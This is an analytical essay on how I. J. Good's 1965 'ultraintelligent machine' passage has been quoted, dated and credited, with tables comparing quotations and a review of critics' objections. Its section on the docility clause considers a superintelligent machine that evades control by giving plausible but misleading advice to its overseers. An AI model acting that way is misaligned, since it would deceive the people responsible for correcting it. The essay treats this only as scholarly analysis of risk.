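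The drug example is harder to answer because Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, and a clinical trial takes time however clever its designer is. But the drug already exists when the trial begins. If that makes it an invention, people could still have plenty of work without needing to invent anything. Frey counts a breakthrough as an invention only once it improves lives, so he and Good disagree partly about what "invention" means. They also disagree about partnerships between people and computers. Good valued them for the years before the ultraintelligent machine, while Frey expects them to remain better than machines alone.

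Frey overlooked an objection that Good himself had provided. In the sentence Frey was quoting, Good qualified his claim that the machine would be the last necessary invention.

In Boys Who Cried AI, an online collection of failed predictions, *I. J. Good* quotes only the dated forecast, as far as "will be built", and classes it as incorrect because no machine matched general human intelligence by 2000. That is true, but Good had said only that the machine was "more probable than not". Nearly half of all events given a chance slightly above one half should fail to happen, so one failure is only weak evidence that Good's estimate was unreasonable.

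### Eleven quotations compared

The table lists eleven dated quotations from 1993 to 2026. Most come from writers who were prominent in the debate about superintelligence, and the Roanoke College page is included because its source is known. The sample is not random and leaves out some well-known books, including Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion*. It also leaves out paraphrases such as Bostrom's slogan. *What is the Singularity?*, the copy of Vinge's essay on the website of Kurzweil's writings, has no separate row because it repeats Vinge's quotation.

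| Year | Writer or page | Definition and explosion | Last-invention clause | Docility clause | Survival sentence | Dated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Vinge | kept | kept | kept | left out | joined on |
| 2005 | Bostrom | kept | kept | cut | left out | left out |
| 2010 | Chalmers | kept | kept | cut | left out | mentioned separately |
| 2011 | Loosemore | kept | kept | cut | left out | left out |
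| 2013 | Yudkowsky | kept | kept | cut | left out | left out |
| 2013 | Barrat | kept | kept | cut, then restored | quoted separately | left out |
| 2014 | Bostrom | kept | kept | kept | left out | left out |
| 2017 | Tegmark, in Nautilus | kept | kept | kept | left out | left out |
| 2017 | Roanoke College | left out | kept | cut | quoted separately | left out |
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | kept | kept | cut | left out | left out |
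| 2026 | Frey, in the Taipei Times | paraphrased | kept | cut | left out | left out |

All eleven quotations include the last-invention clause, and none includes the science-fiction sentences or Good's citations of his earlier work. Seven omit the docility clause, three keep it, and Barrat quotes the passage both with and without it. Excluding Barrat, one of the five quotations up to 2013 includes the docility clause, compared with two of the five since then. These numbers are too small to show that writers became more careful after Barrat's complaint.

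The rows are also not independent. The person who made the Roanoke College list copied Barrat, and Yudkowsky may have copied Chalmers, so a single decision to cut the clause could account for several rows. Adding the undated quotations would change the proportions, since Impett and the reposted essay have the clause and organism.earth does not. A count of quotations also doesn't measure how many people read each one. Vinge's essay has one row, but readers could find it on many websites, always with the docility clause.

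## Wrong dates and wrong names attached to the passage

Most writers date Good's paper to 1965, the copyright year of the volume that contains it. A few give 1964, when Good finished the text, or 1966, the year listed on the publisher's website. Some writers wrongly credit the last-invention line to Nick Bostrom, and the University of Cambridge named the wrong publication for the paper.

### Five possible dates

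In a note on the paper's first page, Good wrote that it came out of two talks. He gave the first in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version in May 1964.

Good does not say which parts came from which talk. But he must have written some of section 2, which contains the "last invention" passage, after the second talk, because he mentions things he heard at the January meetings, such as a speaker's estimate that a neuron might have 300,000 synapses. So he may not have read the passage aloud in October 1962. The IEEE printed his January talk as a separate twelve-page paper, *The Relevance of Semantics to the Economical Construction of an Artificial Intelligence*,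 for which 1963 is the correct date.

Good's reference list probably changed after May 1964. It includes a book of his own dated 1965 and two items "in press" for that year. One of these is "The Human Preserve", which *Spaceflight* published in September 1965, so Good had presumably finished the list by then. This fits publication in 1965, though it doesn't rule out copies reaching buyers a few months later.

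| Year | What happened | When to use this date |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | October: talk in Los Angeles | for the start of the work that became the paper |
| 1963 | January: IEEE talk; April: first draft | when asking what could have influenced Good |
| 1964 | May: amended version | for when he finished writing |
| 1965 | copyright date of volume 6 | when citing the paper |
| 1966 | date on the publisher's website | when looking for the online record |

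The best evidence for 1965 is the copyright date. Virginia Tech's record of its reprint of Good's paper gives it as "©1965". The computer science bibliography dblp also lists the paper in *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965).

The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* uses the earlier date in its headline and then quotes Good's note, so readers can see where the date comes from. Rough Type's *The last invention*, a blog post from about the end of 2012, also dates the paper to 1964 but gives no reason. Its writer pictures Good working "in the shadow of the bomb", and the date of writing suits that argument better than the date of publication. The date of the first draft would suit it better still, since Good finished that draft only six months after the Cuban missile crisis.

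No writer seems to have dated the paper itself to 1963. Barrat comes closest to dating it to 1962, but he gives that year for the idea. Frey's "mid-1960s", in the Taipei Times, is broad enough to cover the dates of the finished text, the copyright and the publisher's record.

### How 1966 got into circulation

The later date comes from a page that scholars have good reason to trust. Elsevier, which now owns Academic Press, sells Good's paper on ScienceDirect under the heading "Volume 6, 1966, Pages 31-88". The page does not explain the date. The paper's identifier contains the digits 08, which in Elsevier's numbering normally stand for the year it was assigned, so the record probably dates from 2008, more than forty years after the book. Whoever created the record may have known that the volume went on sale in early 1966, or may have made a mistake.

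Other reference pages have since copied the 1966 date. One online bibliography dates Good's paper to 1966, and so does *Scientists in silico?* (2017), which quotes the passage through "need ever make" and ends the quotation with an ellipsis. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that saved a copy of the ScienceDirect page, gives 1965 in its title and description but 1966 in its list of details.

Misdating Good's paper by one year matters little to the history of the idea, except when comparing Good with other people. Von Neumann lectured on automata in 1949, Good finished writing his paper in 1964, and Marvin Minsky published a prediction about self-improving programs in 1966. Von Neumann's lectures also came out as a book in 1966, so dating Good's paper to that year would make the three men seem to have published similar ideas almost at once.

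### An abstract Good did not write

ScienceDirect also supplies an abstract, which it calls a "Publisher Summary", although Good's paper has none. The abstract begins with the definition from page 33 rather than the survival sentence that opens the paper. Its six sentences are Good's, taken from different parts of the paper, some with light edits.

| Sentence of the abstract | Where the wording comes from |
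|---|---|
| 1. What an ultraintelligent machine is | first sentence of the passage |
| 2. It could design better machines | second sentence of the passage, first half |
| 3. Designing it requires a better understanding of the brain or thought | introduction |
| 4. The subassembly theory partly explains meaning and recall | conclusions |
| 5. The machine must embody both memory and meaning | introduction |
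| 6. The theory explains various psychological effects | conclusions |

The editing did not improve the text. The editor changed Good's statement that memory and meaning "both will need embodiment" in the machine to "both needs embodiment", and turned "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as" into a plain statement of what such a machine is.

The cut in the second sentence is a more important change. The abstract stops at "even better machines", just before Good predicts the intelligence explosion, so it includes the premises of his argument without the conclusion. It also omits the survival sentence, the last-invention clause and the docility clause. It is a decent summary of the whole paper, because four of its six sentences, like most of the paper, concern the brain or the theory of meaning. But a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what Good thought the machine would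 do to the world.

Copies of the abstract omit the label that identified it as the publisher's. The bibliography with the 1966 date labels it only "Abstract", and organism.earth puts it under the title of Good's paper without saying who wrote it. Readers of either page could easily mistake it for Good's own summary, or even his opening lines. The abstract in Virginia Tech's record comes from Good's introduction, so it is a better guide to how the paper begins.

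### Errors that the missing text could have prevented

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* says that Good "first pointed out" in 1965 what might happen when machines increase their own intelligence. It then quotes the passage through the docility clause, but uses an ellipsis to omit a bracketed citation of Good's earlier writings that would have given readers a reason to check the date.

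*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar claim about the singularity, which it says "was first formulated by Irvin Good". It gives the correct page number and keeps the docility clause, but removes the bracket without an ellipsis. Keeping the clause does not prevent this mistake, because the evidence about the idea's age is in the bracket, one sentence earlier. Unusually, flyingpenguin quotes all five sentences with the bracket in place.

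The website You On AI Field Guide wrongly says that Good "published four sentences that founded an entire field". His paper is 58 pages long, and the famous paragraph has five sentences. Most quotations include three of them, so the source of the number four is unclear. The same description mentions a 1965 paragraph but not the paper it comes from. A reader who knew only the quotation could easily assume that Good had published nothing else on the subject.

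Boys Who Cried AI lists Good as "Statistician, Virginia Polytechnic Institute" in its record of a 1965 prediction. He did not move there until July 1967, and the paper's title page gives his addresses in England. The record may be naming the institution where he spent most of his career, but a reader would naturally assume he worked there when he made the prediction. History of Information gives the right place. The mistake seems to be rare, although Virginia Tech's record of the 2005 reprint could lead others to make it, since it names the university as publisher and lists its statistics department.

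Cutting can also separate Good's words from his name. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* includes the third sentence of the passage, with its docility clause, among quotations from Bostrom's book. The sentence does appear in the book, but Bostrom is quoting Good, whom he names just beforehand, as Bookmate's copy of the text confirms. Anyone who copied only the sentence and the book's title from Goodreads would misattribute the sentence to Bostrom. A fuller extract from Good's paper would not have helped, because the missing text is Bostrom's introduction to the quotation.

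### Credit to Bostrom

Others came to associate the line with Bostrom because he had used it without mentioning Good. Five years before his TED talk, World of Weird Things' *the last invention we would ever need…* (2010) credited him with the idea that a hyper-intelligent machine would be "the final invention we would ever need".

The talk strengthened the passage's association with Bostrom. Aegis Dental Network's *What Happens When Our Computers are Smarter Than We Are* (2016), a notice for dentists, repeats Bostrom's version and introduces it with "says Nick Bostrom". The Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an interview with Bostrom, has a pull quote that describes AI as "the last invention humans will ever need to make".

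Neither of these can fairly be called a misquotation. Bostrom did use the sentence in the dentists' notice, and a journalist has no duty to trace every idea in an interview to its source. But readers don't learn that he was restating something Good had published half a century earlier. TED's profile of Bostrom contains a clearer error, because it credits him with Good's own wording.

There seems to be no clear case of anyone crediting the line to Turing, von Neumann or Vinge, although one may well exist. Vinge's essay names both von Neumann and Good, but it would be a likely source of confusion because he quotes them close together.

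### Good and the word "singularity"

Many writers credit Good with the singularity. History of Information does so in its headline, and a bibliography entry for the whole volume, *Advances in Computers* (1966), says that his paper originated the concept. Rough Type calls him the "original Singularitarian". All three credit him with the concept or the outlook, not the word. The claim that he invented the word is false, and real examples of it are hard to find.

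*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) correctly says that Good called his prediction an "intelligence explosion" rather than a "singularity". Barrat says that Good never used the word "singularity", but it appears in the subtitle of a 1974 book on probability that Good wrote with David Osteyee. There it is a mathematical term unrelated to intelligent machines.

The use of "singularity" for a technological turning point goes back to von Neumann. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) quotes his remark about an "essential singularity" and says that people take it as the origin of the current term. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) says that Vinge referred to the concept in 1983, first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1988 and made it popular in 1993. It dates the report of von Neumann's remark to 1957, but the source it cites, Stan Ulam's tribute to him,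 appeared in 1958.

Whether Good originated the concept of the singularity depends on how it is defined. If it is a point beyond which people can't predict the future, von Neumann had described something like it by 1957. If it is a chain of machines designing better machines, Good has a strong claim, but the idea should be dated to his 1958 lecture. A longer quotation would not settle this, because nearly every version of the passage already contains Good's own term, "intelligence explosion". The confusion must therefore come mainly from later writers who treated that term as equivalent to "singularity".

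### The wrong magazine and other slips

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a new research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in an article titled *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. The article begins by saying that in 1965 Good "sat down and wrote a paper for New Scientist". It gives the paper's correct title but the wrong publication, and Good had finished writing the year before. He did write for *New Scientist* in 1965, about the board game Go, and somebody may have confused the two pieces. CSER's article of the same title repeats the error. The university's article mentions Good's claim about human survival, so its writer knew more of the paper than the usual quotation.

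After the passage, *Scientists in silico?* puts Bowden's argument that building a machine with human intelligence is pointless in quotation marks, as though quoting him exactly. The words match Good's sentence word for word, but Good was reporting what Bowden had said on television and did not use quotation marks. Some or all of the wording may therefore be Good's.

Some works also get Good's name wrong. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* calls him "Irvin Good", and *The Singularity Controversy* calls him "John Irving Good". His name was easy to get wrong because he was born Isadore Jacob Gudak, later became Irving John Good, signed his work "I. J. Good" and went by Jack.

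Barrat's chapter on Good contains several biographical errors. It says Good was born in 1915, but he was born on 9 December 1916. It correctly dates his move to Virginia to 1967 but gives his age then as fifty-two, when he was fifty. It also correctly says he was ninety-two when he died in April 2009, which is inconsistent with a birth in 1915. It places him in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, but the naval codebreakers worked in Hut 8. None of these errors affects Barrat's account of the "last invention" passage.

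History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates Vinge's *Omni* column to January 1993, ten years too late, probably because the entry also discusses his NASA paper of March 1993. The wrong date makes the paper look like a follow-up written two months after the column, when Vinge had been writing about the singularity for a decade. The entry also uses Good's term without mentioning him when it says that Vinge gave the name "singularity" to the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine".

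## What the shortened quotation changes in Good's argument

Ending the "last invention" passage at "need ever make" shortens Good's argument and makes its conclusion stronger, whereas misdating the paper to 1966 does not affect the argument. Both versions of the passage include the intelligence explosion, but the shortened one omits the condition that the benefits depend on. Good's view that people should build the machine soon appears only in the full paper.

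### The two arguments in steps

The short quotation gives a reader this argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
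5. People therefore need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

None of these steps says that anyone will build the machine, so the argument is about what would follow if somebody did.

Good never set out his whole paper as one argument. The reconstruction below arranges claims from his introduction, section 2 and conclusions to show how they could support one another.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity.
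2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. A machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money, but if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.
4. An ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, although its value could turn out to be negative.
5. People can probably make the first one from a very large artificial neural network, designed partly by analogy with the brain, and teach it much as they teach a child.
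6. It is more probable than not that they will do so within the twentieth century.
7. The machine could design better machines, or improve itself if it did not want a successor.
8. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, on principles that Good declines to guess.
9. People would need no further inventions, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
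10. Human survival depends on building the machine early.

Good opens the paper with the tenth claim and does not derive it from anything. The fourth claim gives it some support, but a machine could give people a good chance of surviving even if other things could too.

### The docility clause

Omitting the docility clause makes Good's conditional claim unconditional. If the machine were not docile, people would still need to invent at least one more thing, a way of controlling it, without its help. A docile machine would supply the method itself. This may be why Good asked for a machine docile enough to *tell* people something, rather than one that simply obeyed. On this reading, the clause is part of his reasoning, because without it the claim that people need invent nothing more is false.

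Good's condition is a weak safeguard because people would have to trust the machine before they had a reliable way to control it. If the machine is honest and willing to help, its advice is sound, but people need it less. If it refuses to advise them, they at least know that the condition has failed. The dangerous case is a machine that has some reason to avoid control and gives advice that only sounds right. By definition, it far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including finding the flaws in a plan to control it, so they might not be able to tell it from a docile one.

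Good's idea has some merit. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, so people might be able to verify a method of control that they could never have devised. That would help if the method were something like a proof about what a program can do, but not much if it relied on the machine's own account of its goals.

Good's condition also seems to cover only the first machine. The explosion consists of later machines, and he did not claim to know how they would work. A method that controls the first might not work on the tenth, unless each machine is docile enough to explain how to control the next. Good also seems to assume that the machine will be under control to begin with, since he writes of how to "keep" it under control.

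The full paper comes closest to describing how to make the machine docile in its account of teaching. A human instructor would train the first machine by positive and negative reinforcement, which might also be used to encourage docility. But Good discusses reinforcement only as a way for the machine to learn, and never connects it with control. In the 1958 lecture, Good had at least told the builders to give the machines the right aim.

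Dropping this clause greatly changes the last-invention claim but doesn't affect the argument for an explosion, which is complete before the third sentence begins. A writer who wants only the explosion argument can therefore end the quotation earlier. The philosopher David Thorstad does this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he stops at "left far behind" and so omits both the last-invention claim and its condition.

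### The survival sentence

Good wanted people to build the machine soon, but readers can't tell this from the passage and have taken it in other ways. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) quotes the short version, calls it "charismatic and compelling", and suggests that it might inspire "AI Doom" threads on social media. Awret, in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the singularity, treats the same sentences as a prediction. So does the AI researcher Toby Walsh in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*.

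*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) changes Good's argument the most. It credits Good and Bostrom with a "classic chain" of ideas that runs from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to "lethal misalignment", in which machines with the wrong goals destroy humanity. Good's 1965 paper contains the first two ideas. The closest it comes to the third is the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, and a remark that the human race might become redundant.

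These readings of the short quotation are understandable, because "left far behind" and "last invention" can sound ominous, especially to people who have read recent warnings about AI. But Barrat, who knew the survival sentence, took the paper to mean that Good expected "an inescapable and beneficial milestone in human history".

"Beneficial" is a little too strong, though, and quoting only the survival sentence alongside the usual passage would make Good sound surer than he was. He valued the machine at a megakeynes but added that "the sign is uncertain". Suppose the machine would be worth a megakeynes if things went well and would do equal harm if they went badly. With a 60% chance of success, its expected value is a fifth of a megakeynes. At 50% it is zero, and at 40% people should pay to avoid having the machine. Good gave no such probability, so his case for building the machine early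 rests on optimism he did not defend.

Omitting the survival sentence leaves Good's explosion argument intact, but it is a large change because readers who do not know the sentence can easily mistake what he was recommending. It is harder to blame anyone for this omission, because the sentence is two pages away from the passage. People who read the passage as a warning also attribute to Good in 1965 something close to his view in 1998, when he suspected that the machine would lead to extinction.

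### The reply to Bowden

In the passage, Good does not explain why people who could build a machine as clever as a person would build a much cleverer one. He gives a reason in his reply to Bowden: a machine with only human ability would be a waste of money, and an ultraintelligent one might cost only twice as much.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good gives this guess some indirect support. He thought most of the struggle would be in making a machine as intelligent as an ape. If the step from ape to human is comparatively short, the step from human to ultraintelligent machine might be short too. But he also supposed that a careless design might need ten thousand times as many components as a good one to become ultraintelligent. Since he was that uncertain about the amount of hardware, he cannot have had much basis for a factor of two.

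This omission changes Good's argument little. His argument for the explosion begins with a machine that is already ultraintelligent, so it does not need the reply. The omission does remove a guess about how easily people could build such a machine, but Chalmers has since given better reasons for expecting people to improve on a human-level machine.

### The technical sections

The short quotation leaves out Good's expectation that the first ultraintelligent machine would be an enormous artificial neural network. It also leaves out his few suggestions about how a machine could come to surpass people, since the quoted passage simply defines the machine as one that does.

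One suggestion concerns how people recall something from several clues, which may mean more together than separately. Good wrote the probability of a memory, given the clues, as a series of terms. The first terms treat each clue separately, and later ones correct for pairs of clues, then groups of three, and so on. He thought the brain might use only a few of these terms, and that an ultraintelligent machine might use more, with help from a fast conventional computer.

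Good also estimated that a person's attention span is about ten seconds, or twenty of the brain's half-second steps, and thought a machine's might be somewhat longer. Unlike most people, the machine could record all its experiences on film and recall them perfectly.

Good acknowledged that much remained unsolved. He offered "no blueprint", and he wrote that a designer would have to guess which features of the brain matter to thought and which exist only for biochemical reasons. He thought one of the most vital problems was getting an artificial network to form general concepts, as a person forms the idea of a vehicle from buses and ferries.

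These omissions do not affect the argument that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an explosion. They affect the wider case slightly, because the reader loses Good's reasons for thinking that people could build the first machine, though he regarded those reasons as speculative. Good also refused to guess the design of later machines, so mistakes about the first machine, such as the radio links between neurons, need not affect what he says about its successors. His refusal also makes the docility clause look weaker, since people would be seeking control over machines whose workings nobody could foresee.

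### The dated forecast

Good's conclusions forecast an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by then. The passage contains no date, so the passing of time cannot prove it wrong, and a reader who sees only the passage does not learn that Good's forecast failed.

The shortened quotation also leaves out some of Good's caution. He is at his most confident in the quoted passage, where he writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. In his forecast, he was much less sure that anyone would build the machine in time, since "more probable than not" may mean only slightly better than even odds. Without the forecast, he seems both more certain than he was and more successful as a forecaster.

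Shortening the quotation changes Good's argument only slightly. The failed forecast counts against his ideas about how soon people could build the machine, but it doesn't test his ideas about what the machine would do afterwards. El Louadi confuses the two when he writes that after sixty years there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. His criticism would apply better to the forecast, because Good expected the explosion to follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had built one in those sixty years.

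Omitting the forecast matters more when a writer presents Good as a prophet, because readers then need to know what he predicted and when. The quotations page on organism.earth prints the forecast but cuts the clause about the machine being docile.

### The case for quoting the paragraph alone

Many writers quote the passage for its argument about an intelligence explosion, and they have good reasons to leave out the rest of the paper. The passage's first two sentences contain a definition, a premise and a conclusion, so readers can see how the argument works and where it might fail without knowing about cell assemblies or the monetary value of a Keynes.

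Chalmers lost little by using the short version in *The Singularity*, because his argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which Good's paper does not discuss. Good's brain theory might have helped Chalmers somewhat in arguing that people will build human-level AI, but Chalmers's own argument from brain emulation does not depend on any one theory of how brains store meanings.

The intelligence explosion does not depend on such a theory either. Chalmers points out that the argument does not require that the machine be a classical computer "or even that it be a computational system at all". It depends only on what the machine can do. Good himself seems to have separated his theory from the explosion, since he hoped the theory would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine did not use it.

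In his conclusions, Good repeats the last-invention claim without the condition that the machine be docile, and gives the intelligence explosion as his reason. This further supports the short version, since writers who omit the condition can cite Good's own omission if they are accused of distorting his view.

But when Good repeated the claim without its condition, he was summarising for people who had presumably read the condition 45 pages earlier, and most readers of a quotation have not. The reason he gives is also incomplete. An explosion would explain why people no longer needed to invent things for themselves, because machines would be so much better at it, but not why the machines would invent things for people or let people control them. Good was not very careful about the condition when he repeated the claim, but that does not show he had given it up.

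Some writers have cut the docility clause from Good's paragraph, but Vinge and Tegmark kept it, and so did Bostrom in his 2014 book, as Bookmate's copy shows. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a sceptical essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, also includes the clause, so people worried about AI are not the only ones who quote it.

The defence works for the first two sentences, but not for a quotation that ends at "need ever make", because finishing that sentence would take only sixteen more words.

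### What the critics answer

Critics of the intelligence explosion mostly respond to the excerpt. Thorstad uses Good's two sentences to introduce the idea and discusses nothing else in Good's paper. The rest of his article covers growth rates and the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom.

Thorstad's target is also more specific than anything Good wrote. His "singularity hypothesis" is that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calculates that at 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That would leave people far behind, but hardly anyone would call it an explosion. Good predicts in one sentence both an explosion and people being left far behind, and he gives no rate for either, so someone could accept one prediction and reject the other.

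Walsh takes roughly this position. In 2016 he expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted runaway growth. He quotes the passage as far as "need ever make" and raises several objections, which the table compares with what Good says.

| Walsh's objection | In the short quotation | Elsewhere in Good's paper |
|---|---|---|
| A faster mind is not necessarily a more intelligent one | the definition concerns ability, not speed | speed alone will probably not be enough, so the machine must do many things at once |
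| Human intelligence is not a special tipping point | the machine must far surpass even the cleverest person | going from ordinary ability to ultraintelligence might only double the cost |
| People may not be clever enough to build the first machine | no answer | the brain theory and the plan for a neural network |
| Being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it | designing machines is one of the tasks | a machine could improve itself by adding equipment |
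| Each improvement may be smaller than the last | no answer | no direct answer |
| Intelligence may have limits | no answer | for a given cost, there is a limit to a useful attention span |
| Some problems are too hard for any computer | no answer | some calculations would probably be prohibitive even for an ultraparallel machine |

Walsh would have found some replies to consider in the full paper, particularly about building the first machine, as well as support for his points about limits and hard problems. Good's example of a prohibitive calculation is a document-retrieval system that estimates a probability for every combination of index terms. Each extra term doubles the number of combinations, so thirty terms give more than a billion for every document.

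El Louadi sometimes criticizes claims that are in neither Good's paper nor the excerpt. El Louadi writes that Good's process would end in intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects" and cites page 33 for the quoted words, but they are not on that page. El Louadi also treats a fast explosion as Good's prediction, although Good does not say in the 1965 paper how long it would take.

Some of the critics' evidence is also out of date. Walsh wrote that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves, and El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that human researchers were behind every major advance in AI design. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases of AI helping to improve AI, including two from 2026 in which AI systems helped write the code for new systems and ran experiments to improve them. Forethought calls its examples minor and says they automate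 only part of the work. People no longer make all the improvements, though these examples do not amount to the explosion Good described. Forethought also begins its account of the idea with Good's passage, so writers who take the explosion seriously rely on the excerpt, as critics do.

### Diminishing returns

The most serious objection to Good's second sentence is that better machines might find it harder and harder to improve on themselves. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares designing machines with playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. It considers a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its present intelligence. After a time *T*, its intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. Doubling *T* from 1,000 to 2,000 units multiplies intelligence by only about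 2.2, so the growth is barely faster than linear. The post presents this only as a possibility, but argues that the possibility is enough to cast doubt on "unquestionably", which seems right.

This machine would still eventually surpass any fixed level, so it would leave people far behind, but slowly. Chalmers and Walsh both describe a case that is worse for Good's argument, in which each improvement is half the size of the one before, so the total gain has a limit. There would be no explosion in that case, though people would still be far behind from the start, because Good defines his first machine as one that already far surpasses everyone.

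Thorstad gives evidence that research becomes harder over time. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept progressing only by spending far more. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing.

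The comparison with drug and chip research is a good one, but the historical data describe the work of human researchers, whose intelligence stayed about the same while the problems got harder. In Good's argument the researchers become more intelligent too, and the data cannot show whether they would improve faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. This contrast depends heavily on the rating scale. On the usual Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. El Louadi's figures have a similar problem. He reports that annual gains on MMLU, a test of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew.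 But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached full marks.

Good does not discuss diminishing returns from one machine to the next. He comes closest with his guess that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence and his idea that a good design could reduce the number of components by a factor of ten thousand. These suggest that large gains were available at the start, but not that a second or third machine would find gains as large.

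One calculation in the brain theory supports the critics. Good supposed that each cell assembly, the group of neurons that stands for a word, takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex. Two unrelated assemblies would then share about a nine-hundredth of it, three would share a thirtieth of that, and so on. With five billion neurons, the shared part shrinks to a single neuron at between six and seven assemblies, so Good concluded that the brain could not represent how more than about six things interact. Adding a seventh would take about 22 billion neurons, more than four times as many, and each one after that would multiply the number needed by thirty.

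In this respect, a brain's ability grows only with the logarithm of its size, much as in the chess comparison. Good did not consider this a serious disadvantage, because statisticians can usually ignore interactions among so many things. He also admitted that the figure of a thirtieth was largely a guess, and later machines might not use cell assemblies. So the calculation does not show that an explosion would fizzle out, but it gives no reason to think critics who read only the excerpt have missed an answer to their criticism.
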